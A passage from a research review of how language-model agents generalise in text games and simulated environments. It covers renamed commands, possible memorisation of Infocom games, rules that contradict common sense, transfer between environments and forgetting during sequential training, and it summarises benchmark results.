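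### New words for trained tasks

A task can also be new only in its wording. Carta and colleagues (2023) tested GLAM, their fine-tuned 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, on several changes to BabyAI-Text without further training. GLAM's training adjusts the language model's own probabilities, so these tests measure how much those adjustments depend on the words used in training.

| Change | Example | Result |
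|---|---|---|
| New nouns | "tree" | No loss |
| Invented adjectives and nouns | "faze dax" | Success falls by 13% |
| New combination of trained tasks | Pick up one object, then pick up another | 12% success; 7% before training, 5% for random choice |
| Synonyms for the commands | "move ahead" for "go forward" | 12% success, a fall of 87%; 1% before training |
| Everything in French, easiest task only | – | 2% success; 30% for random choice |

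The agent copes well with new object names because the name hardly matters for reaching an object. The agent relies on the description of the object's location, which uses the same phrases for directions and distances as before.

Renaming the commands hurt performance far more. The reward had raised the probability of particular words in particular situations, and only a little of that carried over to their synonyms, although a language model should know that "move ahead" and "go forward" mean the same. Carta and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the command vocabulary. The French result is stranger, because Flan-T5 learned from text in several languages and can translate simple sentences. The agent scored 2%, while choosing commands at random would have scored 30%, so it must have strongly favored the wrong commands.

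The new combination is a weaker test than it looks because the agent had also failed to master "pick up one object, then go to another" during training, so it had no reliable skill to recombine.

Carta and colleagues also compared learning from reward with imitation, on the task of going to an object. GLAM succeeded 82% of the time with familiar words and 74% with invented ones. The same model trained to imitate a perfect scripted player scored 73% and 63%, and a version that imitated GLAM scored 69% and 70%. GLAM lost 8 points with invented words and the model that imitated the scripted player lost 10, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that GLAM is less affected, because the error margins on the imitators' scores are 7 or 8 points. The results do support the smaller claim that GLAM did better than either imitator with familiar words.

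### Games that the model may have read about

A held-out game may still appear in the language model's general training text. GPT-2 may have been trained on text about some of CALM's 28 test games, since the Infocom adventures of the 1980s, including *Zork I*, are well documented. If a model had memorized a solution, its prior would rank the right command first, and the agent would have little left to learn through reinforcement learning.

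Most of the evidence suggests that language models don't recall familiar games completely. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote Tsai and colleagues a walkthrough of *Zork I* that put the brass lantern in the mailbox in front of the house, although the lantern is in the living room. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of the correct walkthrough and asked where various moves would lead. It was right 62.1% of the time about moves in the walkthrough, but only 18.5% of the time about the same paths in reverse.

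Later models have similar gaps. GPT-4.1 mini (2025) failed most of Kim and Hwang's questions about routes in *Zork I*. In Li and colleagues' noisy-room example, the model preferred taking the platinum bar to entering "echo", a mistake it would have avoided if it had remembered a walkthrough.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test in which language models played 25 Infocom games for up to 500 steps each, with the full history in the prompt and the option to return to any earlier point. The models used no other tools and didn't learn between games. The score is the share of a game's essential milestones that the player reaches. Each model played every game twice, once without help and once with the official hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic clues instead of a list of moves. The table shows some of the results. All the models date from 2025, and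 only the last one's name gives its size, 120 billion parameters.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

The hints raised the best models' scores by about 30 points or more, a much larger gain than players who already knew the solutions would have made. Partial recall is still possible, and the benchmark can't show whether GPT-5 beat GPT-OSS because it plays better or because it remembers more. Running the models for longer than 500 steps added little, so they were stuck rather than short of time. They also repeated one of ChatGPT's failures from two years earlier. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded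 in their history.

Stronger models still do poorly on human-written games. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) have since extended their *TALES* benchmark to 76 model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in the 2026 version. The models get a short prompt and no list of admissible actions. They do well on computer-generated games and simulated chores, but on 54 human-written Jericho games the best agents score less than 25% of the available points in 100 steps.

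Game length is a more likely explanation for these scores than recall. The TextWorld games in the benchmark take about 14 steps to solve, while the Jericho games take about 87 on average and some need more than 500, so an agent limited to 100 steps cannot get full marks in the longest ones. If recall drove the scores, the order would probably be reversed, because the human-written Jericho games are the ones with published walkthroughs.

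Cui and colleagues point out that nobody can directly audit what a model knows from pretraining. An experimenter could still use Carta and colleagues' method to estimate how much a model's score on a famous game depends on recognizing it. Renaming the places, objects and monsters in *Zork I* would leave the gameplay unchanged, but a model that relied on having read about the original should do worse.

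## Environments whose rules contradict common sense

A language model's general knowledge still applies to a new chore in ALFWorld, because mugs still belong in cabinets and fridges still cool things. Other environments have equally ordinary descriptions but different rules, so the model gives most of its probability to an action that fails. *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021) describes common sense as a prior about how an environment behaves, and lists as an open question how an agent can unlearn part of it, or choose not to apply it, when it no longer fits the game.

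Learned values can outweigh a wrong prior if the gap between the actions' values is large enough relative to the prior's strength. But the agent first has to try the action the prior makes unlikely and receive some reward from it.

### Wrong beliefs, missing beliefs and ignored feedback

An agent can fail in such an environment because the model is wrong about what an action does, doesn't know about a local limit (such as Overcooked's cutting board holding only one item), or sticks to its plan after feedback from the environment contradicts it.

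*Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) gives clear cases of the first two failures. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to run household chores in a simplified version of VirtualHome. At each step the program lists every action whose preconditions hold, and the model picks one. In some runs the model first writes a plan, which the program adds to later prompts as a guide. The agent can take up to 20 actions per attempt, and the researchers ran each chore 50 times.

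The agent succeeded in throwing away an apple in only 2% of attempts. It usually picked up the apple and opened the bin, but then mistakenly chose "drop", which in this simulator only takes an object out of the agent's hand. To get the apple into the bin, the agent has to choose "put in". When the researchers added the sentence "you must put the apple in the bin" to the task, success rose to 40% without a guide and 88% with one written in the simulator's own commands. When they instead removed "drop" from the available actions, success rose to 68% without the guide and 100% with it.

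Brushing teeth fails for a different reason. The toothpaste is closed, and to open it the agent must hold it in one hand and keep the other free. The model usually picks up the toothbrush as well, and its list of available actions then does not include opening the tube. It succeeded 12% of the time without a guide. A hint that it would need a free hand raised this only to 28%, while starting with the tube open raised it to 100%. Borro and colleagues suspect that the model could not work out how to free a hand.

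*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of an ALFWorld task in which the agent ignores feedback. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, has to put a cool mug in a cabinet. It holds the mug at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge and types "cool mug 3 with fridge 1". The game returns "Nothing happens", and the agent fails to recover within its 50 decisions. A second agent, which had learned in earlier tasks that cooling works only at the open fridge, finished in ten. The rule is hardly strange, but ALFWorld doesn't explain the failure, so the agent has to guess which of its assumptions was wrong.

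### A television that is already on

Borro and colleagues also repeated four of the chores after switching on the television and opening the bin, the fridge and the microwave. In the next table, the agent either carries out the model's written plan without observing the house again, or chooses each action from the list of possible ones, with the plan as a guide. The rows differ in what information the model had about the house when it wrote the plan.

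| Information for the plan | Plan alone, normal house | Plan alone, altered house | Step by step, normal house | Step by step, altered house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0% | 69% | 66% |
| List of objects | 29% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| Objects and fixed properties | 39% | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Objects, fixed properties and current states | 36% | 13% | 75% | 77% |

Plans written in advance failed almost completely, even when the prompt stated that the fridge was open. The step-by-step agent did much better, probably because the list of possible actions reflects the real state of the house.

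Success at watching television fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the row. Throwing away the apple became easier in three of the four rows, presumably because the bin was already open, and this offset part of the loss in the averages.

Borro and colleagues attribute many errors to differences between the environment the model "envisioned" and the one it was in. They note that the model never sees the formal definitions of the actions, the simulator's internal state or the exact goal conditions. This explanation fits the apple example well but the plate-washing example less well, where they concede that other definitions of a washed plate would be just as valid. In the altered house, they changed only the starting state, not the rules, so the experiment is a mild test of a misleading prior. The agent also had no rewards to learn from.

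### Terminal agents in altered software environments

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on terminal agents, which are language models that complete computing tasks by typing commands. They define an environmental novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a successful attempt, while the instruction and the success test stay the same and the task remains solvable. For example, a successful attempt may save its result in the folder /workspace, although the instruction doesn't state that the folder is writable. In the altered version, the folder is read-only, and the agent has to discover this without being told.

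They built the altered tasks automatically:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times, and the program keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then lists the assumptions behind these attempts and builds environments that each break one of them.
3. The program keeps an altered environment if the original reference solution fails there, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task in at least one of eight new attempts.

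The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of tasks from one of three collections.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

On the other two collections, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The size of these drops depends on task selection, because the researchers kept only changes that defeat the original solution. The selection also favors GPT-5.5, which had already solved every altered task at least once.

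Models that noticed the change often failed to adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized it in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. When Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instruction, the models regained on average 72% of the performance they had lost, so most of the difficulty lay in finding out what was wrong.

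Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks did little to improve this ability. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 36.3% to 56.9% on unaltered tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered, the model reached 27.6% on new altered tasks and did about as well as before on unaltered ones.

This study tests only language-model agents, none of which combines a prior with learned Q-values. The results therefore show how well a model revises its plan within one attempt, but not how much experience a learner needs to outweigh a bad prior.

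Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, trained agents for ALFWorld and WebShop to withstand disturbances to the model itself, such as noise in its internal activations or lower numerical precision. In WebShop, pruning 20% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers nearly wiped out the performance of an ordinary trained agent, and their method reduced such losses. The agents' observations and the environments' rules did not change.

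### Decoy keys

The EvoBelief experiments include a world in which the prior is wrong by design. Wang and colleagues used MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds to which BabyAI belongs. Each game has two rooms, a locked door, three keys and a box in the far room that the agent must pick up. The red key matches the door in color but doesn't open it. The blue key opens it in the first 20 games and the green key in the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch.

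Two versions add more counterintuitive rules, and a third is milder. In the first, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the second, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must toggle the door again with empty hands to open it. All the agents use Claude Haiku 4.5. WorldEvolver stores past events and facts drawn from them, while EvoBelief writes explicit rules, tests them by experiment and acts only on those that pass.

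| Version | Games | Prior only | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box needs a shut door | 1–20 | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Box needs a shut door | 21–40 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Door needs a second toggle | 1–20 | 2% | 7% | 78% |
| Door needs a second toggle | 21–40 | 0% | 17% | 82% |
| Milder version | 1–20 | 48% | 20% | 83% |
| Milder version | 21–40 | 50% | 27% | 78% |

In the two harder versions, the agent with only its prior won one game out of 240. Stored experience didn't reliably help, since WorldEvolver did worse than the prior alone in the milder version. Without deliberate experiments, EvoBelief's rules never gathered enough support for the agent to use, and it did no better than the prior alone.

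Wang and colleagues also permuted the names of all the colors and rooms. EvoBelief won 81% of these games and the agent with only its prior won 7%, compared with 70% and 1% under the original names. EvoBelief had learned what the keys did without needing their usual names. The experiment did not include an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with or without a language model.

### Reinforcement learning when the key stops working

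Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, ran reinforcement learning starting from a misleading prior that they knew exactly. They note that language models playing the puzzle game *Baba Is You* keep acting on familiar rules after experimenters change them, but that nobody knows how strong such a model's prior is or what the ideal response would be. They therefore trained small models from scratch on 9 million written games.

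In these games, an agent must clear obstacles such as a locked chest, and each obstacle has two tools beside it. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer always does. Both kinds of failure produce the same reply, "nothing". If the rule changes with probability ν, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

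For ν = 0.05, the probability π that the hammer works is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. If the agent has only one attempt left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. The ideal agent therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The written games came from a simulated player that switched tools with probability π(*k*), and the models learned to do the same. After two failures, they assigned the hammer a probability of 56%. Training with GRPO then corrected this prior, raising the hammer's probability to 77% after two failures and lowering it from 22% to 10% after one.

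Training failed when the hammer was too unlikely at the start. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rarer in the written games. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When it was one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the hammer's small probability by a further quarter to a half. Most runs learned either all nine tested rules or none, which suggests they learned a general habit of trying the other tool.

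GRPO learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A run's chances therefore depend on how many groups contain a success with the hammer.

Suppose 5% of problems have changed, and each attempt at a changed problem has a 2% chance of switching to the hammer and winning. The standard budget of 102,400 attempts gives 25,600 groups of four, of which 1,280 face a changed problem and about 99 contain a success. With groups of 256, the same budget gives only 20 groups that face a changed problem, so at most 20 can contain a success. In the experiments, a run's chance of learning to switch was 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

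With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which no run had learned before. With a KL penalty, runs needed about 50% more successful groups to learn it.

These models have at most 85 million parameters and the games use 108 words, so the threshold of 35 won't apply to a large model in ALFWorld. The experiment also didn't test a learner without a prior. Such a learner would choose evenly between the tools and try the hammer often, but it would first have to learn how to play.

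### Compared with learning from scratch

A prior that is wrong about one step may still be better than none. Suppose a task needs four commands in a row and the agent has 15 to choose from each time. If it chooses uniformly at random, it succeeds on average once in 50,625 attempts. If a prior gives the right command a probability of 25% at three ordinary steps and 1% at one step that contradicts common sense, the agent succeeds once in 6,400. With two such steps it succeeds once in 160,000, which is about three times worse than choosing at random.

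*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. It alters Crafter, a survival game on a grid in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. In the altered worlds, cows may attack, lava may be harmless, and mining stone may yield diamonds, which the agent then needs to build a table. PPO and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world, trained from scratch for a million steps in each world. The other agents used GPT-4, either with ReAct or with an added step that writes down the rules the agent has inferred. The scores are average rewards, with one point per achievement and small adjustments for health.

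| What changed | PPO | DreamerV3 | GPT-4, ReAct | GPT-4, inferred rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Survival | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Crafting and mining | 2.1 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Terrain, survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Terrain, crafting and mining | −0.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Survival, crafting and mining | −0.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
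| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The clearest sign of a harmful prior comes from the world with changed survival, crafting and mining, where DreamerV3 lost 17% of its original reward and the ReAct agent lost 81%. But DreamerV3, which has no common-sense prior, lost more than half of its reward in a different world that combined all three kinds of change, so some of the altered worlds are simply harder. Averaged over all seven, DreamerV3 kept 68% of its original reward and the ReAct agent 60%.

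The results of learning from scratch also depended on the algorithm. DreamerV3 beat the GPT-4 agents in most worlds, but PPO lost to them in nearly all. Neither comparison is fair, because the learners saw images and practiced for a million steps, while the GPT-4 agents read descriptions and had a few games at most. When Tang and colleagues gave the ReAct agent the rules of the world with changed survival, crafting and mining, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. It earned 7.9 in the original game with the rules, so the model apparently still tends to act on habit even when it has the rules.

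*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) compares the same kind of learner with and without advice, but the advice is less faulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program that chooses actions in a MiniGrid task, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions. A DQN then used the program to get started and to guide its exploration.

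The return of the DQN without advice stayed near zero throughout. With one skill broken, most of the advised agents reached a return of about 0.9 within roughly half a million steps. With two broken, the slowest advised agent leveled off around 0.6.

The agent's performance depended heavily on how it used the advice. When Kadkol and Wong trained the Q-network directly on the program's actions, the agent's return started high, collapsed to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7, with one skill broken. The successful version learned which situations were promising but began with the same value for every action, so it had no initial preference for wrong actions to correct.

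Random actions are a mild fault because they are sometimes right. The program with a random key pickup still scored about 0.88 on its own. Advice that contradicts the rules would probably do more damage, because it would steer the agent away from the right action every time.

There seems to be no experiment that trains the same learner with and without a language model's prior in a text environment whose rules contradict that prior. Yan and colleagues' agents would suit one, but not in ALFWorld, where their plain DQN almost never earned a reward, so DQN-Prior would do better whatever the rules were. In Overcooked, an experimenter could swap the functions of the cutting board and the serving counter, then count how many games DQN-Prior and the plain DQN each need to deliver a salad. Repeating this with one, two and three altered rules would show at what point DQN-Prior starts to need more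 games than the plain DQN.

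## Transfer to a different environment

Unlike freezing the prior, fine-tuning an agent in one environment changes the prior it starts with in another, which can help or hurt its performance there.

Xi and colleagues measured transfer by using GRPO to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment and testing them in four others. Three of the environments are WebShop, ALFWorld and a version of BabyAI with longer commands such as "go to". In SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

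### From easy tasks to hard ones

They first tested transfer within each environment. They sorted the tasks into easy and hard based on the untrained 7B model's results, then trained on only one group. The table shows the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
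| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks gave more than 90% as much improvement as training on hard tasks. Defining hard tasks as those on which the 7B model did badly may exaggerate that model's gains. But the 3B model was not used to sort the tasks, and training on easy WebShop tasks still raised its score on the hard ones from 10.6 to 75.3.

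Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, by at most 2.4 points.

### Away from home

The next table shows the 7B model's scores after training in a single environment. The last row gives the average change from the untrained model's score for the four agents trained in other environments.

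| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |
| Average change from training elsewhere | +3.9 | −0.1 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +10.6 |

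Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Most of the 7B model's gain in other environments comes from BabyAI. Without the BabyAI column, the average gain is 1.7 points.

The clearest success is transfer from SearchQA to WebShop. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1 and the 3B model's from 15.3 to 23.0. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar, gets irrelevant products and picks one from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item. Both environments reward good search queries, but training in WebShop added only 2 points in SearchQA.

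### The agent that relied on a list

BabyAI training caused the largest drop, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of available actions that their version of BabyAI shows at every step. They argue that the agent comes to depend on the list, plans less well over long tasks, and then fails to produce valid commands when the list is missing.

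Two other results don't fit this explanation. ALFWorld and TextCraft provide no list either, yet the same agent scored slightly better there than the untrained model. The 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after BabyAI training, its largest gain from training in any other environment. Dependence on the list may be part of the 7B model's problem, but some other factor must determine when it matters.

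As in Jericho, a list of legal actions makes learning easier. When Schmied and colleagues removed it from the prompt in tic-tac-toe, the average return after fine-tuning was 0.45 instead of 0.75. Training two agents in BabyAI, one with the list and one without, and then testing both in WebShop would show whether training with the list hurts transfer.

### Targets that resist transfer

On average, training in other environments didn't improve either model's performance in SearchQA or ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. ALFWorld responds to an invalid command with "Nothing happens", which doesn't show an agent trained elsewhere how to correct slightly wrong habits.

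There is separate evidence that this message greatly reduces agents' success. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) reports that agents treat "Nothing happens" as a description of an empty scene, not as a sign that they have broken a rule. Adding a software layer that explains the constraints raised a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate in ALFWorld from 73.9% to 93.3% without changing the model.

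Strict checking and sparse feedback can't be the whole reason. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on both, and on the other three properties Xi and colleagues use to classify their environments, yet TextCraft is one of the easier targets. One difference is that TextCraft has three kinds of command and ALFWorld has thirteen, so there are fewer ways to make a mistake in TextCraft. SearchQA has only two kinds of command, but training in SearchQA itself added just 15 points for the 7B model, so training elsewhere had little room to improve the score.

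### How the agents fail

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight categories.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Instruction misinterpretation | Misunderstands the prompt or answers in the wrong format |
| Guessing or fabrication | Makes up information that it could have looked up |
| Action execution failure | Issues a command that the environment can't interpret |
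| Constraint prioritization failure | Satisfies a minor requirement at the expense of a central one |
| Confirmation bias | Feels sure of its answer and stops checking |
| State or memory inconsistency | Forgets earlier results and repeats finished steps |
| Logic or numerical deficit | Makes an error of reasoning or arithmetic |
| Termination protocol failure | Stops too early or never gives the final command |

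Confirmation bias accounts for more than 10% of failures in every setting. Guessing causes a similar share of failures in SearchQA whether the agent trained there (23.8%) or elsewhere (21.2%), so it looks like a weakness of the model that training doesn't remove. Inconsistent memory in WebShop is more specific to transfer. It causes 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere, which aren't used to keeping track of long product pages.

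### A second study finds losses

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model could do almost nothing in ScienceWorld at first, so they warmed it up with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded games. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three training runs.

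| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by a little over 4 points on average. Liu and colleagues list the admissible actions in every prompt, so a missing list can't explain the drops.

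Both studies found that most of what an agent learns does not transfer to other environments, but Xi and colleagues found a slight gain there and Liu and colleagues a slight loss. The difference may come from the models' starting points. Xi and colleagues began with untrained models, which could pick up general habits, such as answering in the required format, in any environment. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned such habits during its warm-up, so it had more to lose.

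*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld with GRPO, then tested it on WebShop, where it completed 5.7% of tasks. Chen and colleagues measured 5.2% for the same model without any further training, so training on ALFWorld barely helped. When the agent also learned to predict how the environment would respond, it completed 10.8%. Its average WebShop score, which includes partial credit, rose from 13.2 to 44.8, so the agent probably bought a product much more often but seldom exactly the right one.

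Liu and colleagues also looked for properties of a training environment that limit the drop in scores in other environments. Training on ScienceWorld and Sokoban, which both have long observations and long tasks, lowered those scores the least. To test the effect of longer observations, they added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about a dusty mug, to the observations in about half of the training games. This raised scores in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below those of the model before reinforcement learning, so the extra text reduced the drop without producing real transfer.

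Written reasoning made a larger difference. After training in ALFWorld, an agent that wrote out its reasoning before each command completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while an agent trained to answer directly completed 1.0%. In ALFWorld itself, the direct agent scored 9 points lower than the reasoning agent in this comparison and 4 points higher in another that started without the warm-up. Success in the training environment is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has learned something it can use elsewhere.

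### Changing only the commands

WebShop and ALFWorld differ in the knowledge they require, their observations and their commands. Xi and colleagues' 20 pairs of environments can't separate the effects of these differences, since no pair differs in just one of them. They also used a single model family and default training settings, and eight attempts by the same trained agent don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

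Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed only the names of the commands, keeping the tasks, the rules and the descriptions of what each command does. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless symbols. The agents learned by imitating recorded games, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, with the two renamed versions averaged.

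| Environment | Untrained, original names | Untrained, new names | Trained, original names | Trained, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| BabyAI | 46.8 | 64.6 | 79.9 | 81.9 |

In ALFWorld, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one once the command names changed. It kept typing "go to" even after the environment had repeatedly rejected the command, although the prompt gave "navigate to" as the new name. In WebShop and BabyAI, the same model lost little or no performance. Other trained models did much worse in WebShop, with one falling from 61.2 to below 5, so the effect depends on the training as well as the environment.

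GLAM's failure with synonyms in BabyAI-Text shows that learning from reward can produce the same dependence on particular words. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found it in models that learn to call software functions. New changes to the names and layout of the functions cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. Their remedy works on the model's action probabilities:

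1. The program replaces every function name with a neutral label, such as "function 01", and keeps the descriptions.
2. It makes a second version of the prompt with new labels in a new order, and adds a slightly worse copy of each function.
3. It reads from the model the probability of choosing each function under both versions.
4. It adds the KL divergence between the two distributions to the training loss.

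The penalty pushes the model to give equivalent functions the same probability whatever their names, which it can do only by relying on the descriptions. This recovered 10.5% of accuracy under new changes, without loss on the original layout. Varying the layout during training also helps, but Tajdini and colleagues found that it protects less well against kinds of change not included in training.

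### Changing only the story

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving. The player investigates a disease outbreak in one game, a computer fault in another and a diamond theft in the third. None of the three language models they tested was trained on the games.

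The story strongly shifted the models' choices. All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the theft game. These preferences fit stories about doctors, technicians and detectives, but they weren't always useful. Reading more correlated with success in the computer game, while talking more in the disease game and testing more in the theft game correlated with failure in two of the three models. These correlations are between sessions, so they don't prove that the habits caused the failures.

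An action prior can therefore change with a game's subject even when the best strategy might not. An agent that learns by reinforcement in the computer game that reading works well will still start the theft game with a preference for tests, and nobody has yet measured how much of the learned correction would carry over. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models gained no reliable advantage when the same text games used familiar names instead of nonsense syllables. The rules of those games are arbitrary, so a large monster may require a small weapon.

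### Training in several environments

Because skills transfer so poorly between environments, a developer who wants an agent for several environments may have to train it in all of them. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of their environments. After the second stage, the agents scored only 2 points lower on average in the first environment. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where an agent's score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training in SearchQA.

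The paper also reports that these agents match or exceed agents trained only in the second environment. The agents can work in both environments, but in the paper's table of final scores, only 5 of the 20 did better in the second than agents trained only there, and the average was 2.3 points worse.

The order of training affected the agent's scores in environments it had not trained in. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft and 24.1 in ALFWorld, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0 and 14.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that going from helpful to sparse feedback works like a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

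Agents trained in all five environments one after another performed about as well as agents trained on a random mixture, with the most forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. The experiments covered only a few of the 120 possible orders. A practical disadvantage of the mixture is that every environment must be available from the start.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting in *ACLArena*, where they trained a model on mathematics, search, online customer service and instruction following, in that order. Its score on search questions was 45.2 after the search stage, 14.6 after customer service and 33.5 at the end. The search and customer-service stages both began with supervised fine-tuning, which they found changes the model's parameters more broadly than reinforcement learning does.

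Supervised fine-tuning alone can erase earlier skills almost completely. In *SAPD* (2026), a model trained this way on WebShop, ALFWorld and then a search task fell from 51.6% to 2.3% on WebShop. With the paper's distillation method, it kept a score of 50.8%. *RL's Razor* (2025) may explain this. It reports that, across training methods, forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning moves it less. But this can't fully explain the results in *ACLArena*, where the search stage also began with supervised fine-tuning and lowered the mathematics score only from 25.8 to 23.3.

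Training on a wide range of environments may produce more transfer than training on one or two. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generates many families of environments with hidden rules for the agent to discover. Training improved scores by 0.56 on new tasks from the training families and by 0.63 on unseen families with the same kind of problem. The gains fell to 0.24 when the decisions had a different structure and to 0.16 when the agent had fewer chances to probe the rules.

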